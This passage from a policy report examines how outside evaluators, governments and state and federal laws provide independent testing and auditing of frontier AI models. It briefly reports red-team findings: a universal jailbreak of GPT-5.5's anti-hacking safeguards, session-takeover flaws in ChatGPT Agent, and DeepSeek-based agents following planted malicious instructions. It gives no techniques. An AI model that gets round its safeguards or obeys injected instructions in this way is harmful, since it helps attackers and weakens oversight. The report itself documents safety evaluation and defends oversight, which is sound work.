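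Job offers from developers can also create a financial conflict of interest. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's rules for its pilot address the same problem with conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that a developer has valued so highly may still care what that developer thinks of it.

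### When the company can decline to invite it back

An evaluator that accepts no money from a company still depends on the company for future access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had already admitted that a similar concern influenced their drafting.

METR has so far kept its access despite its open criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it had offered anyone. But METR is unusually well known, and excluding it would attract attention. A company could quietly end a less prominent evaluator's contract, and the public would probably never hear why.

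The new agreements make it easier for evaluators to complain. Transluce can take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo may explain the conditions of its work. These rights make it more embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse access, but they don't oblige it to invite anyone back. Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI. This is one argument for a draft bill in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

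OpenAI's pilot has not yet produced results. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until spring. The lists of refused requests and missing evidence in their reports will deserve as much attention as the findings. If OpenAI refuses little and the evaluators still find faults, the promise of "employee-like access" will begin to look less exaggerated.

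## What have governments and laws done to build outside expertise in AI?

Governments now employ people who can find serious faults in frontier models, but most governments can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The main exception is the European Union, which can legally demand access. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

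### Two institutes that test by agreement

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The institute also helps outsiders who never deal with a developer. It gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and in 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

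The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that outside experts can find a flaw but, without legal power, can't make a company wait while they check the fix. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not run the tests it needed to check the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no British law required it to wait.

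The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway gives no example of CAISI softening a finding. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

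Some of CAISI's bluntest published findings concern DeepSeek's open-weight models, which it could download without asking the company. In 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and may have political reasons to be harder on Chinese models, so its bluntness about DeepSeek doesn't prove that needing American companies' consent makes it gentler with them.

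Politics also affects who works at CAISI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department was hiring Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it. Transformer cites a report that the department changed its mind during the hiring formalities and chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science.

### The model that Britain did not get to test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model to the British safety testing institute, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The institute had never missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In April, it had been one of the few bodies outside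 the United States with access to the first Mythos.

In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A fuller explanation emerged on September 24. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico had learned the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

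Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and has not confirmed that this request was its reason. It had good cause to take such a request seriously, because in June the US government had used export restrictions to cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. The security argument has some merit for a model that is good at hacking. But the British institute had already handled an earlier Mythos model, and a test of safeguards is much less useful if it happens only after release.

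Anthropic was still open to some outside examination. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) notes that in the same week the company promised "wide-ranging access" to METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's incidents. METR's work may have been as useful as a British test, but the British government had no say in the arrangement.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the next day that the institute would keep its early access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access for a country without its own frontier developers can depend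 on a foreign government as well as a company.

### An American review that few people have read

The US government reviews some powerful models before release under a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The administration finished the framework by August 1 and previewed it with selected technology companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that smaller companies and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions. More than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

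The administration showed the framework to some of the companies it reviews, so one good reason for keeping test questions secret, that a developer could train a model to pass them, hardly applies here. Researchers outside government can't check whether the tests are any good or learn from them. The framework may be building expertise among officials, but it does little to build expertise elsewhere.

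### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that neither institute has. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

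The European Commission's power to evaluate models under the EU AI Act is the closest equivalent in AI to the access NASA had to Toyota's throttle software. The Commission doesn't need the developer's consent, but it does need people who can interpret what it receives. It can draw on its own AI Office and a scientific panel of independent experts. The Act also lets the Commission decide when to evaluate a model, so a developer could go for years without an examination.

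Routine outside testing comes instead from a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 working days counts as a proper search.

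The exception for a failed search accounts for the shortage of evaluators and avoids forcing companies to hire unqualified ones. It also means developers get less outside scrutiny when few independent people have the necessary skills. A company that offered poor terms might receive no suitable applications and then proceed without an outside test, though it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

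### Illinois adds audits to disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish documents, report serious incidents and tell the truth about their safety practices. A developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could truthfully answer that none were. California legislators had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

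SB 53 helps outsiders in two other ways. It protects certain employees who report dangers, which makes it safer for them to share inside knowledge with the authorities. It also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could let university researchers run large experiments if it is built.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies "independent verification" as the new element. The four laws stood as follows in December 2026:

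| Law | In force? | What it gives outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes; enforcement since August 2026 | Model access for the Commission and experts it appoints |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Published frameworks and reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | No; starts January 2027 | Published frameworks and reports |
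| Illinois SB 315 | No; disclosure and whistleblower duties start January 2027 | Independent annual audits from January 2028 |

Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor must examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

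The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, sets more detailed terms. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and take no copies or notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can request the report, but the developer can redact that copy too.

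The law gives auditors a right to see records, so their access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with the company. Its weakness is that they check whether a developer has followed its own framework, as the law requires, and the developer chooses the risk thresholds in that framework. An auditor could therefore correctly certify a company that had made weak promises and kept them. The audit section also doesn't require anyone to test a model or explain its behaviour, so an auditor might confirm that a developer had run the deception test it promised without finding out whether the test could detect deception.

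The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a company might care more about the embarrassment of a bad report.

The bill would also let developers follow federal rules instead, if those rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress has not passed any such rules, but the White House has obtained a promise that sounds similar.

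### Hiring an auditor by the end of December

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety, and on December 3 they agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by December 31 each will set up its own safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor. By January 31 they will set minimum internal standards for controlling their models, and they aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the same date.

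Six companies have four weeks to hire auditors if they don't already have suitable ones. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the four-week deadline by hiring a firm that had never examined a frontier model. The accord may still create paid work for evaluators, which could help them hire people, but a developer that picks the auditor and writes the contract can keep the work shallow.

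### Who would examine models under the federal bills?

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with independent audits among its requirements. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, one with a duty to undergo outside audits, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two rivals:

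| Bill | Who would examine models | When they would do it | The government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent verification organisations | Under a testing system set up by a new regulator | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Must approve a model before release |
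| SAFE AI Act (draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use and before release | Sets safety standards and can block release |

The SAFE AI Act would give examiners the deepest access. It would also include checks before a developer uses a model internally, which would cover models still in testing, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and it has one Republican backer.

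A law can place government evaluators at OpenAI, but it is harder to find people who know what to look for there. NHTSA had legal powers over Toyota and still had to borrow engineers from NASA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on another proposal for federal review, warns that such a review would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. But it suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

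Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, prefers private verifiers. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could attract people whom the government can't afford to hire. It could also reward leniency if developers choose the verifier, because a firm that finds many faults may lose clients to one that finds few. The success of this approach would depend on whether verifiers faced real consequences when a model they had passed caused harm.

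The developers' chief executives disagree about the same choice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei wants a federal agency like the FAA, with power to block a release at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Hassabis's body could probably pay specialists more than a government department could, but the companies it examines would fund it. Critics also worry that large developers could use any complicated certification system to keep out smaller competitors.

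Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

### Permission to test without being sued

Most outside researchers don't work for an institute or an appointed auditor. They use ordinary accounts. Developers' terms often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, although a safety test may require them. A researcher who tries can lose the account and, in the worst case, be sued.

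In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). More than 100 researchers backed the idea in an open letter. The technical safe harbour matters more from day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

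Some developers already promise not to sue people who report security weaknesses under their rules. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay for such reports, published standard terms in January 2026 that companies can adopt for AI research. These promises are easy to make and they help, but the company that makes one generally decides what counts as good faith and can change its policy.

The EU code offers firmer protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a model after its release and publish what they find. The evaluators must not misuse users' data, deliberately disrupt the service or seriously endanger the public. Signatories can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. American researchers would benefit from the same terms, particularly the limit on delay.

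Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids breaking digital locks, but exemptions protect vehicle repair and security research. Researchers studying AI asked for a similar exemption. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The researchers had complained about account bans, query limits and filters that blocked certain requests. The Office concluded that an exemption would not solve these problems because they came from companies' control of their own online services, not from section 1201.

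That reasoning is sound for most of the complaints. A car owner already has a copy of the engine's software and needs only legal permission to bypass the lock. A researcher studying ChatGPT has no copy of the model, and a copyright exemption would not oblige OpenAI to keep the researcher's account open. But the refusal left some uncertainty for anyone whose test does involve bypassing a technical barrier, and the Justice Department's computer crime section had favoured protecting good-faith AI research. Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the round due to end in 2027.

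Brundage and colleagues want developers and legislators to adopt safe harbours for auditors as well, provided the auditors follow established good practice. This condition is meant to avoid protecting careless work, and it requires somebody to decide what good practice is and who follows it.

### Who would audit the auditors?

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialities. For example, an organisation might qualify to check a developer's computer security but not to investigate whether its models deceive people. This would help buyers and regulators, who may be unable to tell whether a confident consultant is skilled in interpretability research.

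One proposal would also create a permanent body to supervise auditors' work, because accreditation tests an auditor at one moment. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges and can bar them from that work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

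A supervisor of this kind would need to see the evidence behind an audit, including material the developer had redacted from the public report. Access to this evidence would partly solve the problem METR's readers faced, when nobody else could check how METR had interpreted Anthropic's secret data. But the supervisor would also need specialists, and it would have to recruit them from the same small field as the auditors and developers. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities can't match.

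The main objection to compulsory audits is that if a law requires more audits than qualified people can do, developers will hire unqualified auditors, who will check that documents exist and sign a report. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, warn that it could become "a checkbox exercise". The Illinois bill offers some protection by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence. But it counts experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise, so a general audit firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists. The audit section names no body to judge whether those specialists are good enough.

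A rough calculation suggests that thorough audits of five AI developers would need about 15 full-time specialists. METR's team at Anthropic did the work of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, mostly on one question. If each developer needed five investigations of that size every year, the total would be about 690 person-weeks a year, with each specialist working 46 weeks.

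Fifteen people is a manageable number, though the total would be higher with managers, security staff and people to check the results. It is harder to find people who are as capable as METR's team and have no ties to the company they examine. Money would help, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give auditors steady demand. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

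The delay in the Illinois law may be useful for the same reason. Developers and the organisations that hope to audit them both have about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. An evaluator can hire and train people more confidently for work that the law will require in 2028 than for a voluntary assessment that a developer may not repeat.
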